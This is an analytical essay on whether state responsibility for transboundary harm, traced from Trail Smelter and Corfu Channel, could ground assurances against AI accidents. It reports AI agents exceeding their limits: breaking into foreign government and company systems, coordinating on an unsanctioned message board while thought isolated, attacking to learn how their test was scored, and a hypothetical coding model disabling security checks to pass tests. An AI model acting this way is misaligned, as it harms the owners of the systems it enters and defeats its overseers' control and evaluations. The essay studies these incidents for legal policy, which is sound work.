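# State responsibility for transboundary harm as a basis for assurances against AI accidents

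## What would an assurance against AI accidents promise?

An assurance against AI accidents is a promise by one state to others about unintended harm from the AI systems under its jurisdiction. It covers what the state will do to prevent such harm, how it will report any that occurs, and who will repair the damage. The states that can give one are frontier states, where companies develop or run the most capable AI systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defines frontier AI as the general-purpose models that are the largest yet in training compute (the computing power used to build them) and that may pose significant risks to national security. Recipient states typically develop no such models.

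A government may stay out of frontier AI because it cannot afford the computing, or it may give frontier AI up as its side of a bargain, much as most countries gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In either case it is still exposed to other countries' AI agents, because its hospitals, banks and ministries share the internet with them. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or logging in to other computers, without a person approving each step. In 2026, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics. Cory Alpert wrote in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that nobody suggests Washington ordered this, and that OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either.

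A promise not to attack does not cover accidents. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, work out how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could send signals that would harm its own interests if it went back on them, or take steps that made it unable to carry out such a threat. Even if all of that worked, the adversaries would know only what the United States would choose to do, and accidents are not chosen. A state that receives a promise of restraint worries about the other side's intentions, now and after the next change of government, while a state that receives an assurance against accidents, which may well be an ally, worries mostly about competence. A few measures could serve both purposes. Patell and Guest list writing sovereignty into model specs, the documents in which developers set out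 how their models should behave, and a model that had learned to respect foreign sovereignty might also keep out of foreign computers when nobody was watching it.

### Accident, attack and misuse

Suppose a factory stands a few kilometres from a border and the wind usually blows across it. If a filter fails one night and the fumes kill orchards on the other side, that is an accident. The same damage would be an attack if the government had told the manager to open the valves, or a crime if an extortionist had broken in and opened them.

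With AI, an accident is harm from a system that no state or person intended. It can come about in at least three ways.

- **Malfunction.** The system fails at its task. A water utility buys a foreign model to schedule its pumps. After an update the model misreads the units on a pressure sensor and shuts the pumps down, and a town has no water until morning.
- **An agent exceeding its instructions.** A shipping firm tells its agent to find the cheapest slot at a foreign port. The booking system shows none. The agent finds a password that somebody left in public code, logs in as an administrator and cancels other firms' bookings to make room.
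- **A misaligned system deployed at scale.** Training has given the system aims that differ from those its developers meant it to have. A coding model has learned that passing tests earns approval, so it switches off security checks that make tests fail. Thousands of firms use it, and a year later the same weakness sits in the payment systems of forty countries.

An assurance about the pumps would be very different from one about the coding model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) uses the political scientist Louis W. Pauly's scheme, which sorts risks by their complexity and by how long the response takes. The pumps belong at the easy end because the harm is limited to one town and one night, and the loss is easy to calculate. Insurers are already piloting policies for comparable losses from chatbot errors. The coding model belongs at the other end, where the harm is diffuse and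 slow and where, according to Tran, private insurance has coped badly.

Deliberate use by a state is easier to recognise in principle. An example would be a defence ministry directing an agent to black out a neighbour's power grid during a border dispute. In misuse, a private actor has the same capability, as when a gang rents an agent and locks a foreign hospital's records for ransom. In both cases somebody intended the harm, and long-standing rules cover how to deal with them. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, sets out the rules for states, which may not use AI agents to undermine another state's sovereignty or to interfere coercively in its affairs. Police and prosecutors deal with gangs. An accident leaves nobody to deter or prosecute, so the remaining questions are whether someone took enough care and who bears the loss.

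The law separates accident from misuse less neatly than this. According to the same post, states arguably owe a duty of care over the agents they allow in their territory, and that duty covers both malfunctions and misuse. Some cases also mix the two. A gang's agent may spread from the one hospital it targeted to a whole health service. An intelligence agency may send an agent to copy files and find that it has deleted them. The agency did not intend the deletion, but it did intend the break-in, so the victim would have good reason not to call the deletion an accident. The text of an assurance would need to settle such cases, or the state giving it could use the word "accident" as an excuse.

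The victim also usually sees the effect well before it learns the cause. Alpert worries that leaders in an acute crisis may have only minutes, and may mistake an accident for an attack. That danger is a large part of the case for the second promise below.

### Care, warning and repair

A frontier state could promise to take precautions, to warn and help when something goes wrong, and to ensure that somebody repairs the damage. A factory's neighbour would want similar promises: inspections of the filter, a phone call when it fails, and money for damaged orchards.

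A promise of **care** comes closest to existing law. In its articles on preventing transboundary harm, the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of jurists, asks the "State of origin" to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other states, or at least to minimise the risk. The Commission prefers prevention because compensation often cannot restore what was lost. For example, orchards take decades to grow back, and a leaked health record cannot be made secret again.

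The recipient of a promise of care cannot easily see whether the giver is keeping it. The promise may also fail to prevent harm when it is kept because, as Tran argues, even sophisticated risk assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once a system is in use.

A promise of **warning** is less demanding for the state that gives it. Under the Commission's prevention articles, the state of origin draws up contingency plans and, in an emergency, notifies the states likely to be affected "without delay", which the Commission takes to mean as soon as it learns of the emergency. It must also pass on all relevant and available information. In the factory example, a warning lets farmers bring their animals indoors. After the break-in at the port, the useful information would be which accounts the agent used, what it changed, whether it is still running and how to shut it out. A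 frontier state could go further and promise to preserve the agent's logs and lend engineers. If the recipient believed it, early notice would also make clear that the incident was not an attack.

A state can give notice without admitting fault. The Commission treats emergency measures as separate from any claim over liability, so warning should be the easiest promise to obtain.

**Repair** is the expensive promise. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) recognize that accidents may happen even when a state has fully complied with its duties of prevention. The Commission wants innocent victims to get prompt and adequate compensation rather than bear the loss themselves. The operator, the company that runs the hazardous activity, would be the main one to pay, and victims would not have to prove fault. Industry or state funds could cover a shortfall.

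A state could therefore promise repair by undertaking either to pay foreign victims itself or to ensure that they can get compensation from the company. The second promise is weaker but would still be useful, because victims of cross-border harm, as Tran points out, face uncertainty over which courts have jurisdiction and compensation standards that vary from country to country. According to Tran, AI scholars have focused mostly on prevention and comparatively little on who pays after harm occurs.

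### The legal terms

Would such a promise add anything to what states already owe one another? The answer depends on a handful of legal terms.

International law comes mainly from **treaties**, which bind the states that join them, and **custom**, which can bind states that never signed anything. Custom is "a general practice" that states have "accepted as law", according to the International Law Commission's summary of its work on the subject. "Accepted as law" means that states act from a sense of legal right or obligation rather than habit, according to Just Security's *The 2018 Annual Report of the U.N. International Law Commission*. For example, if governments everywhere restrain factories near borders, the practice is custom only if they do it because they think the law requires it, and not out of courtesy.

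The **no-harm rule** of customary international law requires a state to take care that activities under its jurisdiction do not cause significant harm to other states. Robert Quentin-Baxter, who began the International Law Commission's work on liability, said that a state in whose territory a danger arises "owes other States a duty to contain that danger" (quoted in Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). An assurance could restate this rule, or it could be a treaty that goes beyond it.

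The Commission's prevention articles define **transboundary harm** as harm in places under another state's jurisdiction or control, whether or not the two states share a border. This definition suits AI accidents because AI systems can cause harm at any distance. The harm must be "significant", which means more than detectable but not necessarily serious. It must also arise through an activity's physical consequences, a limit the Commission chose to exclude the effects of monetary and similar policies. Harm from fumes plainly meets this condition and harm from stopped water pumps probably does, but copied health records are a much harder case.

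**State responsibility** is what follows when a state breaks an international obligation. The standard text is also the Commission's work, available as the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). An act or omission is wrongful if it counts as the state's own conduct and breaches an obligation. The state must then stop the wrongful conduct, make reparation and, where circumstances call for it, offer guarantees of non-repetition. An assurance against accidents differs from these guarantees because it is given before any breach has happened.

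The rules of **attribution** determine whether conduct counts as the state's. The conduct of government bodies does, even when they exceed their authority or contravene instructions. Private conduct counts only in special circumstances, chiefly when the state instructs, directs or controls it, or later adopts it. So if a private company owns the factory, the fumes are not the state's act, but a government inspector's failure to inspect the factory is an omission attributable to the state.

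The same reasoning applies to AI. The Partnership on AI's post treats agents' actions as not directly attributable to a state, so a claim after an accident at a private company would normally rest on what the government failed to do. The absence of a human behind the harm would not excuse the government. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases this point on human rights law, under which states must protect life against natural disasters and disease as well as against people, and can bear responsibility when a threat from their territory reaches another country. However, the Partnership on AI's post cautions that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and agents may do things that nobody foresaw.

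The government must exercise **due diligence**, meaning reasonable effort in proportion to the risk. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct because the test is how the state behaved, and the Commission says expressly that the state does not guarantee that no harm will occur. If inspectors checked the filter properly and it failed anyway, the state has broken no duty. The details are still unsettled. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* reports that the Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, and that the first report by its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, in April 2026 acknowledged a lack of clarity.

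**International liability** is a duty to compensate for harm from a lawful activity even where nobody broke an obligation. Pemmaraju, a former special rapporteur, explains that the International Law Commission separated it from state responsibility because the law on wrongful conduct does not help when a state takes due care and serious harm still follows. But states have accepted such liability for themselves essentially only for activities in outer space, as the Commission noted in 2006. For other activities, the operator usually pays, if anyone does. Under present law, a careful frontier state would therefore owe the victims of an AI accident little or nothing out of its own funds, and an assurance could add most by filling this gap.

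### How much weight the Commission's texts carry

The Commission's texts are influential, but they are not treaties, so no state has ratified the articles on state responsibility. Governments argued about this again in the General Assembly's legal committee in late 2025. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* records that several delegations wanted to negotiate a convention, while others feared that talks would upset a balance that courts already rely on. Some said that the articles already largely reflect customary law. The United States, the most important frontier state, was noncommittal. Its statement, Thornton (2025), *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, called the articles useful guidance and noted the range of views. The resulting resolution commends the articles to governments and puts the question back on the Assembly's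 agenda for 2028.

The other two texts differ in legal weight. For the prevention articles, the Commission could cite the scholars Patricia Birnie and Alan Boyle, who found "ample authority" for regarding provisions of its draft as a codification of existing law. The Commission deliberately made the 2006 principles on compensation weaker, casting them as a non-binding declaration, and did not try to establish which parts were already customary law. A recipient state that wants a promise of repair therefore cannot count on those principles and would have to get the commitment from the frontier state in writing.

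## What happened when AI agents crossed borders in 2026?

On 18 June 2026, an agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. It is the closest case yet to the accidents an assurance would cover, because a company from a frontier state was running the agent and an ally had to deal with the result.

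### The Medicare breach

The agent's task in an internal test was to find out what Australia spends on medicines, according to Stone's *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026). OpenAI later said that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

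Much of what followed is known from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then obtained both public and non-public data from the Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. It was already early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, so some accounts give that date.

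OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the model saw patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The portal is separate from the systems that hold patients' records, and the government has found no evidence that the agent reached any. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) that the data the agent took has since become public.

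The main identifiable harm is therefore the clean-up work. Services Australia's analysts worked on the case overnight, and the agency brought in the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence service. Stone asked officials how much staff time this had taken and what other work had to wait, but nobody could tell him. Clean-up work of unknown scale would be a weak basis for a claim of significant harm.

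This account is incomplete, and some of it relies on OpenAI's own statements. As Stone points out, AI companies hold almost all the evidence a victim needs to work out what an agent did. Other Australian systems were also involved besides the Medicare portal. Bot Mutiny's incident-tracking blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts four government systems, and OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), refers to "websites" in the plural. Far less is public about the other three.

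### Eighty-four days

Most of the anger in Australia was about the delay in reporting the breach. The dates below come from the tabled documents and the accounts by Stone and Bot Mutiny.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email |
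| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells the Signals Directorate |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach in New York (24 September in Australia) |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found out only because a break-in at another company in July prompted it to review what OpenAI, quoted in Information Age, called "billions" of evaluation and training runs. Stone cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned months before July that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, and that their warnings went unheeded. If the report is right, OpenAI had reason to expect trouble, which would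 matter to any later argument about whether the harm was foreseeable.

For the remaining 30 days, OpenAI knew about the breach and did not tell Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the apology, the company had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It eventually wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. Stone finds this hard to excuse. A commercial directory puts OpenAI's Australian staff at about 75, the company had retained a firm with four registered lobbyists, and its representatives were used to arranging calls with ministers' offices. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach, and that he did not know whether Altman was aware of it.

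Australia also lost time. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, so the email sat unread for almost 36 hours. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it, and twelve before anyone at Services Australia contacted OpenAI with questions. A deadline for companies would not have shortened that part of the delay.

### Germany, Hugging Face and the other developers

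OpenAI's agents had already crossed a border in the spring. A swarm of them took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The public learned of it only in early September. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such cases and said it was working with dozens of regulators around the world, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). MLex, but not van Benthem, identifies the site as Wikipedia in Germany.

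The July break-in that set off OpenAI's review was at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, and this disclosure came much faster than the one in the Australian case. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

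Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Cory Alpert's Lowy Institute article describes an attack by Anthropic's agents that continued for hours after the company's logs showed that the target was out of bounds. *The Indian Express* reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems, and CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

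The victims were mostly private companies, and it is not always clear that the harm crossed a border. Hugging Face, for example, has its headquarters in New York. The German and Australian cases are better evidence about accidents between states than the others.

None of these incidents is known to have caused large-scale harm. They show that agents can enter foreign systems without anyone intending it, and that their developers may take months to notice. We can't tell from them what governments would do after an accident that shut hospitals or emptied bank accounts, or reliably estimate how often such incidents happen. The known cases come largely from companies searching their own logs, and the search is unfinished. OpenAI's logs run to petabytes. By late September it had notified "dozens of third parties" about its models' activity, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should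 be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

### Whom Australia blamed

Albanese blamed OpenAI, which he said had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and he raised the matter directly with Altman. After the apology, he called the company constructive and open in its dealings with the government. By then OpenAI had offered money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and described new safeguards (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

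At first a prosecution looked possible. Albanese told reporters in New York that there would "be legal consequences", according to Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*. A taskforce was to consider both law enforcement and new legislation. Services Australia would not say whether it would go to the police. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that Australia should prosecute.

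Blaine Hattie, a lawyer the magazine also interviewed, pointed to the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, where the difficulty is intent. An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company was at fault for an act it may neither have directed nor foreseen, which Hattie expected to be very difficult. Dana McKay of RMIT University was less willing to treat the agent's behaviour as a surprise, and called the word "misaligned" a bit disingenuous because developers program these models to overcome obstacles.

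OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to a *Guardian* report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). On 10 November, reporters asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law. He did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Associated Press reported the same day that it was unclear whether the breach had violated any Australian law.

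Australia instead started to change its law. Albanese announced a safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and legislation is due in 2027. Developers would have to maintain security controls, allow independent checks of their models and notify the government rapidly of incidents. Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies, though several are tentative. Under one, the government would only "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, and under another it would explore legal protection for developers who report accidents and near misses.

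A third calls for officials to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anybody meant to break in. The test is close to the due diligence that international law requires of states, but Australia would apply it directly to a foreign company.

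This approach has limits. The Associated Press describes the planned standards as covering frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. OpenAI operates there and has staff in the country. But an agent can reach an Australian server even if its developer has no business in Australia, and such a developer has little to lose by ignoring the standards. Outsiders also cannot easily judge whether the measures fit the problem, because the government has published the review's recommendations but not the review itself. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. He called the direct effects of the breach minor but warned that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious.

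### Where this left Washington

The Australian complaints and the measures of 10 November concern OpenAI and other developers, not the United States. They do not show whether the Australian government raised the breach privately with the US government, what answer it got, or whether any government has invoked US responsibility. Van Benthem wrote on 2 October that the year's incidents had so far been between companies, or between companies and governments, and that relations between states might become relevant later. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A foreign claimant would also want a finding of that sort.

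The breach was still awkward for Washington. Alpert points out that the White House has been offering American AI to its allies as "trusted technology", on the assumption that a company's nationality reliably predicts how its AI will behave. He argues that after the Medicare breach, a company's nationality is no longer a security guarantee. If the agent had been Russian or Chinese, Australia would have taken the intrusion for a deliberate political act. Australia can infer something about the people who build the technology from its alliance with the United States, but in Alpert's view it cannot infer what the technology will do.

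One break-in by an internal test model is not enough to show that American systems are no safer than anyone else's, and Alpert does not claim it is. His narrower point holds up well. Stone notes, citing *The Washington Post*, that OpenAI's agents also made attempts against US government sites, so they did not avoid even the company's home state.

Nationality did seem to matter afterwards. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hall that Australia wants OpenAI in the country and so the two "should be able to figure it out". Australia also had weeks to investigate. Alpert contrasts this with a case reported by CNN. In the same month, US forces prepared to intercept a ship in the Middle East because they believed China was using it to move parts of a nuclear weapon. Officials checked the intelligence before the interception went ahead and found that a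 chatbot had made it up.

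## Where does the no-harm rule come from?

The usual starting point for the no-harm rule is the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941 and concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter. If Australia had wanted to hold the United States responsible for the Medicare breach, its lawyers would probably have begun there. The arbitrators found the idea behind the rule in decisions going back at least to the Alabama case, in which Britain had to pay the United States for letting Confederate warships leave British shipyards. But they knew of no earlier international ruling on polluted air or water.

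### A smelter seven miles from the border

The smelter stood at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of Washington State. A private firm, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, owned it. The smelter processed lead and zinc ores, which gave off sulphur dioxide. In 1925 and 1927 the company built two 409-foot stacks and expanded production. Its monthly sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons in 1924 to about 10,000 in 1930. These figures, and most of what follows, come from the texts in Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952).

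The fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees. J. H. Stroh, a farmer, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that it was causing damage, and paid a number of farmers. In 1928 local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent, and the private settlements stopped. By then the US government had raised the matter with Canada, and that August the two governments asked a standing US-Canadian body to investigate.

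The International Joint Commission's unanimous report, *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931), recommended a payment of $350,000 for all damage up to 1 January 1932. This sum excluded local businesses' lost trade and the county's lost taxes as "too remote and indefinite". The company was already spending more than $10 million on plants to turn the sulphur into acid. The Commission wanted it to keep cutting the fumes until they did no damage in the United States, except occasionally in unusual weather. The United States rejected that exception, and in February 1933 it complained that the damage was continuing.

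The two countries signed a convention in Ottawa on 15 April 1935. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 for damage before 1932. A tribunal of one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman would decide whether the smelter had done damage since then, what was owed for it, whether the smelter had to stop doing damage, and under what rules it should operate. The tribunal was to apply American as well as international law, and to look for a solution "just to all parties concerned".

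### The awards of 1938 and 1941

The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000, less than 4 per cent of the claim. The award was made up of $16,000 for timberland and $62,000 for farms and other land.

The arbitrators took their method from American nuisance cases. For farmland, they measured the loss as the fall in the land's rental value, which usually equalled the value of the crops that had failed to grow. They used sulphur dioxide recorders, weather data, and crop yields inside and outside the affected area to estimate what a field would have yielded in clean air. For forest, they counted the value of the usable timber destroyed. They accepted approximate figures, on the principle that a wrongdoer should not escape payment because the exact loss is hard to prove. But neither government had surveyed the timber at the start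 of 1932, and the arbitrators complained that this made their task unnecessarily difficult. A state that expects to claim for an AI accident would benefit from keeping records of how its systems ran beforehand.

The tribunal rejected the claims for livestock and for property in the town of Northport because the United States had not proved them. It also refused to compensate businesses whose customers the fumes had made poorer, because it considered that loss too indirect. Much of the cost of a serious AI accident could be indirect in the same way. If an AI agent shut down a port for a week, a tribunal that followed Trail Smelter might compensate the port but not the local shops that depended on the port's workers.

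The tribunal did not yet know enough to write permanent rules for the smelter, so it ordered a trial period, during which two scientists studied the valley's air. In March 1941 the tribunal found that the United States had not proved any damage since October 1937, and it set permanent rules for operating the smelter.

From then on, the permitted emissions depended on the season, the wind and the turbulence of the air. A recorder stood at Columbia Gardens, between the smelter and the border. In the growing season, if it showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive twenty-minute periods while the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour, or stop them altogether if turbulence was bad. Rain or snow required a cut of two tons an hour. The company had to keep its instrument records and send both governments monthly summaries,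 and investigators from either country could inspect the plant. After 1942 either government could ask for changes, and scientists would decide if the governments disagreed.

A recipient state might learn more from this regime than from the $78,000 in damages. The regime gave the neighbour data, access and a fixed response to a warning sign, none of which Australia had when the agent got into the Medicare portal. But the tribunal refused one American proposal for a set payment whenever readings passed a limit, because it would have hampered the smelter too much.

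The tribunal also ordered compensation for any future damage, even if the smelter obeyed every rule. This is stricter than due diligence, but the money would be due only if the two governments agreed on how to handle the claims.

### The holding and its conditions

The case is famous for the tribunal's holding in its 1941 award that, under international law, "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its ..." so as to cause injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal limited this rule to cases of "serious consequence" in which there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

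The first condition concerns territory. The fumes came from Canadian soil, and the smelter's private ownership did not matter because the tribunal's wording also covers a state that permits others to use its territory harmfully. The smelter's location was clear, but an AI developer, the data centre running its agent and the customer giving the instructions may be in three different countries. The award gives no guidance on which country is the source of the harm in that case.

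There must also be **injury** to the other state's territory or to people or property there. In the smelter case, the tribunal defined damage as what one private person could recover from another in an American court. The holding mentions only injury "by fumes", so anyone who applies it to software is arguing by analogy.

The arbitrators took the requirement of "serious consequences" from disputes between American states. When Missouri sued Illinois over sewage in a river, the Supreme Court refused to intervene because only a case "of serious magnitude" would justify it. The arbitrators also cited a Swiss case in which one canton complained that its neighbour's shooting range endangered its people. The Swiss court would not order the removal of all danger, and it required no more precautions at a range near the border than at one in the interior. A frontier state could argue similarly that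 it owes foreigners the same protection from AI as its own citizens and no more. The threshold has since fallen to "significant" harm, the standard in the International Law Commission's prevention articles.

**Clear and convincing evidence** is a high standard of proof. In another sewage case, New York lost to New Jersey because equally reliable experts disagreed about what the sewage would do. At Trail, both governments had recorders in the valley and could compare readings. After the Medicare breach, by contrast, OpenAI held most of the evidence.

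The holding was about whether the smelter had to stop doing damage, not about whether Canada owed compensation. Canada owed the $350,000 because it had agreed to pay it, and the $78,000 because the convention required the tribunal to set an indemnity for any damage since 1932, serious or not. The case is therefore better authority for a duty to restrain a dangerous activity than for a duty to pay for the damage.

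### Consent, and harm to sovereignty alone

The tribunal could make an award only because Canada agreed to arbitrate, although the arbitrators wrote that Canada had a duty under international law "apart from the undertakings in the Convention". Canada also agreed in advance to carry out the tribunal's decision, and it did not dispute the general principle that a state must protect its neighbours.

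The tribunal pointed out that both countries had an interest in fair rules, because an American company might one day damage Canadian property. Most recipient states have no frontier developers whose accidents could harm a frontier state, so they would have to offer something else to get a frontier state to consent as Canada did.

The other limit is that the tribunal refused the United States' claim for the "violation of sovereignty". Malone concludes in *The Chernobyl Accident*, a 1987 law review article, that a state must show material damage, and that pollution crossing the border is not enough. On this reading, a state would have no claim to compensation if an AI agent entered a government server, looked around and left.

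The Trail Smelter tribunal declined to decide whether the fumes had violated American sovereignty. The only loss that the United States had listed for the alleged violation was the cost of its own investigations, and the arbitrators held that the convention's phrase "damage caused by the Trail Smelter" did not cover it. They also mentioned the *I'm Alone* case of 1935, in which Canada received damages for a violation of sovereignty after the US Coast Guard sank a Canadian ship. So Trail Smelter does not rule out such damages in every case, but it does not support a state that seeks them after an accident.

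The point about investigation costs may matter more for AI. The tribunal distinguished the cost of repairing an injury from the cost of finding out whether there was one, what caused it and how far it went, and held that the second was not damage. Much of the known work by Services Australia and the Signals Directorate after the Medicare breach was investigation. An assurance could easily cover such work by stating that investigation costs count as damage.

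### Mines in the Corfu Channel

The next important case concerned mines rather than pollution. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near the island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice. The *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, although the court never established who had laid the mines. Britain suspected that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but could not prove it.

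The case depended on whether Albania knew about the mines. The judges refused to infer this merely from its control of the waters. But because the evidence in such cases usually lies inside the other state's borders, they let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. It later protested against Britain's minesweeping but not against the mines. To test whether Albanian lookouts would have noticed the minelayers, the Court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past a lookout point on a moonless night. It was clearly visible and audible from the shore.

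In the Corfu Channel case, the judges held that because Albania knew about the minefield, it had to notify shipping and warn the approaching British ships. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania had time to warn the ships, since lookouts reported them about two hours before the first explosion, according to IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016). The judges relied partly on every state's duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that violate the rights of others.

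The Corfu Channel wording suits AI accidents better than the Trail holding does, because it covers rights of any kind and not only freedom from fumes. However, it covers only what a state "knowingly" allows. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 30 days before it wrote to Australia, but its knowledge doesn't count as the American government's, so a claim would have to show that American officials knew too. A frontier state that never asks its developers about accidents would rarely know enough to owe anyone a warning, so a recipient state has good reason to insist that an assurance include compulsory reporting by companies to their own government.

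The judgment does help victims even if they cannot prove that a state knew of a wrongful act on its territory. The state may have to explain the act, and it cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Up to a point, it must say how it has used the means it has to find out. Australia could ask Washington for such an explanation without accusing it of anything.

### From Stockholm to the Nuclear Weapons opinion

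Governments adopted a general version of the rule in 1972 at the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm. Under Principle 21 of their declaration (quoted in Van Dyke, 2006, *Liability and Compensation for Harm Caused by Nuclear Activities*), states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources. They are also responsible for ensuring that activities "within their jurisdiction or control" do not damage the environment in other countries or places that belong to no state, such as the high seas.

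The declaration goes further than Trail Smelter. It covers activities that a state controls outside its territory, and it does not mention fumes, serious consequences or a standard of proof. But it is not a treaty, and it covers only damage to the environment.

States then wrote the principle into a binding treaty, the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, which requires them to prevent pollution damage to other states. In 1992, governments repeated Principle 21 almost word for word in the Rio Declaration and the preamble of the climate change convention. In 1996, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court said that states' general obligation to ensure respect for the environment of other states, and of areas beyond national control, is now "part of the corpus of international law relating ...".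 Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they are among the most authoritative statements of customary international law.

The word "environment" seriously limits how the Court's statement applies to AI. The statement would cover the harm if an AI agent opened the valves at a chemical plant and poisoned a river across the border, but it is hard to see how it would apply if the agent wiped a foreign bank's accounts. The bank's government would have to rely on the wider language of Corfu Channel and prove knowledge, or persuade a court that the same duty of care extends to digital harm.

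### Has one case been made to carry too much?

Some lawyers have long doubted that the Trail award could support a general rule. In 1975 the organisers of the Jessup moot court, a competition for law students, set a problem about cross-border pollution. In notes published by ILSA, they called state practice "rather limited" and predicted that counsel would be "hard pressed" to show a generally accepted norm, even citing Trail Smelter and Principle 21. In 1986 Phillip Trimble of UCLA told the Los Angeles Times that, apart from specific treaties, countries "have not been held responsible for trans-border pollution" (*Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*).

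The sceptics can point to several weaknesses in the award. The arbitrators found no international precedent on pollution, so they borrowed from the US Supreme Court, whose power over American states comes from a constitution those states share. Canada did not contest the basic principle, so the arbitrators heard no argument against it. They also tied their solution to conditions in one valley. Malone accepts the rule but still thinks the case raised many more questions than it answered.

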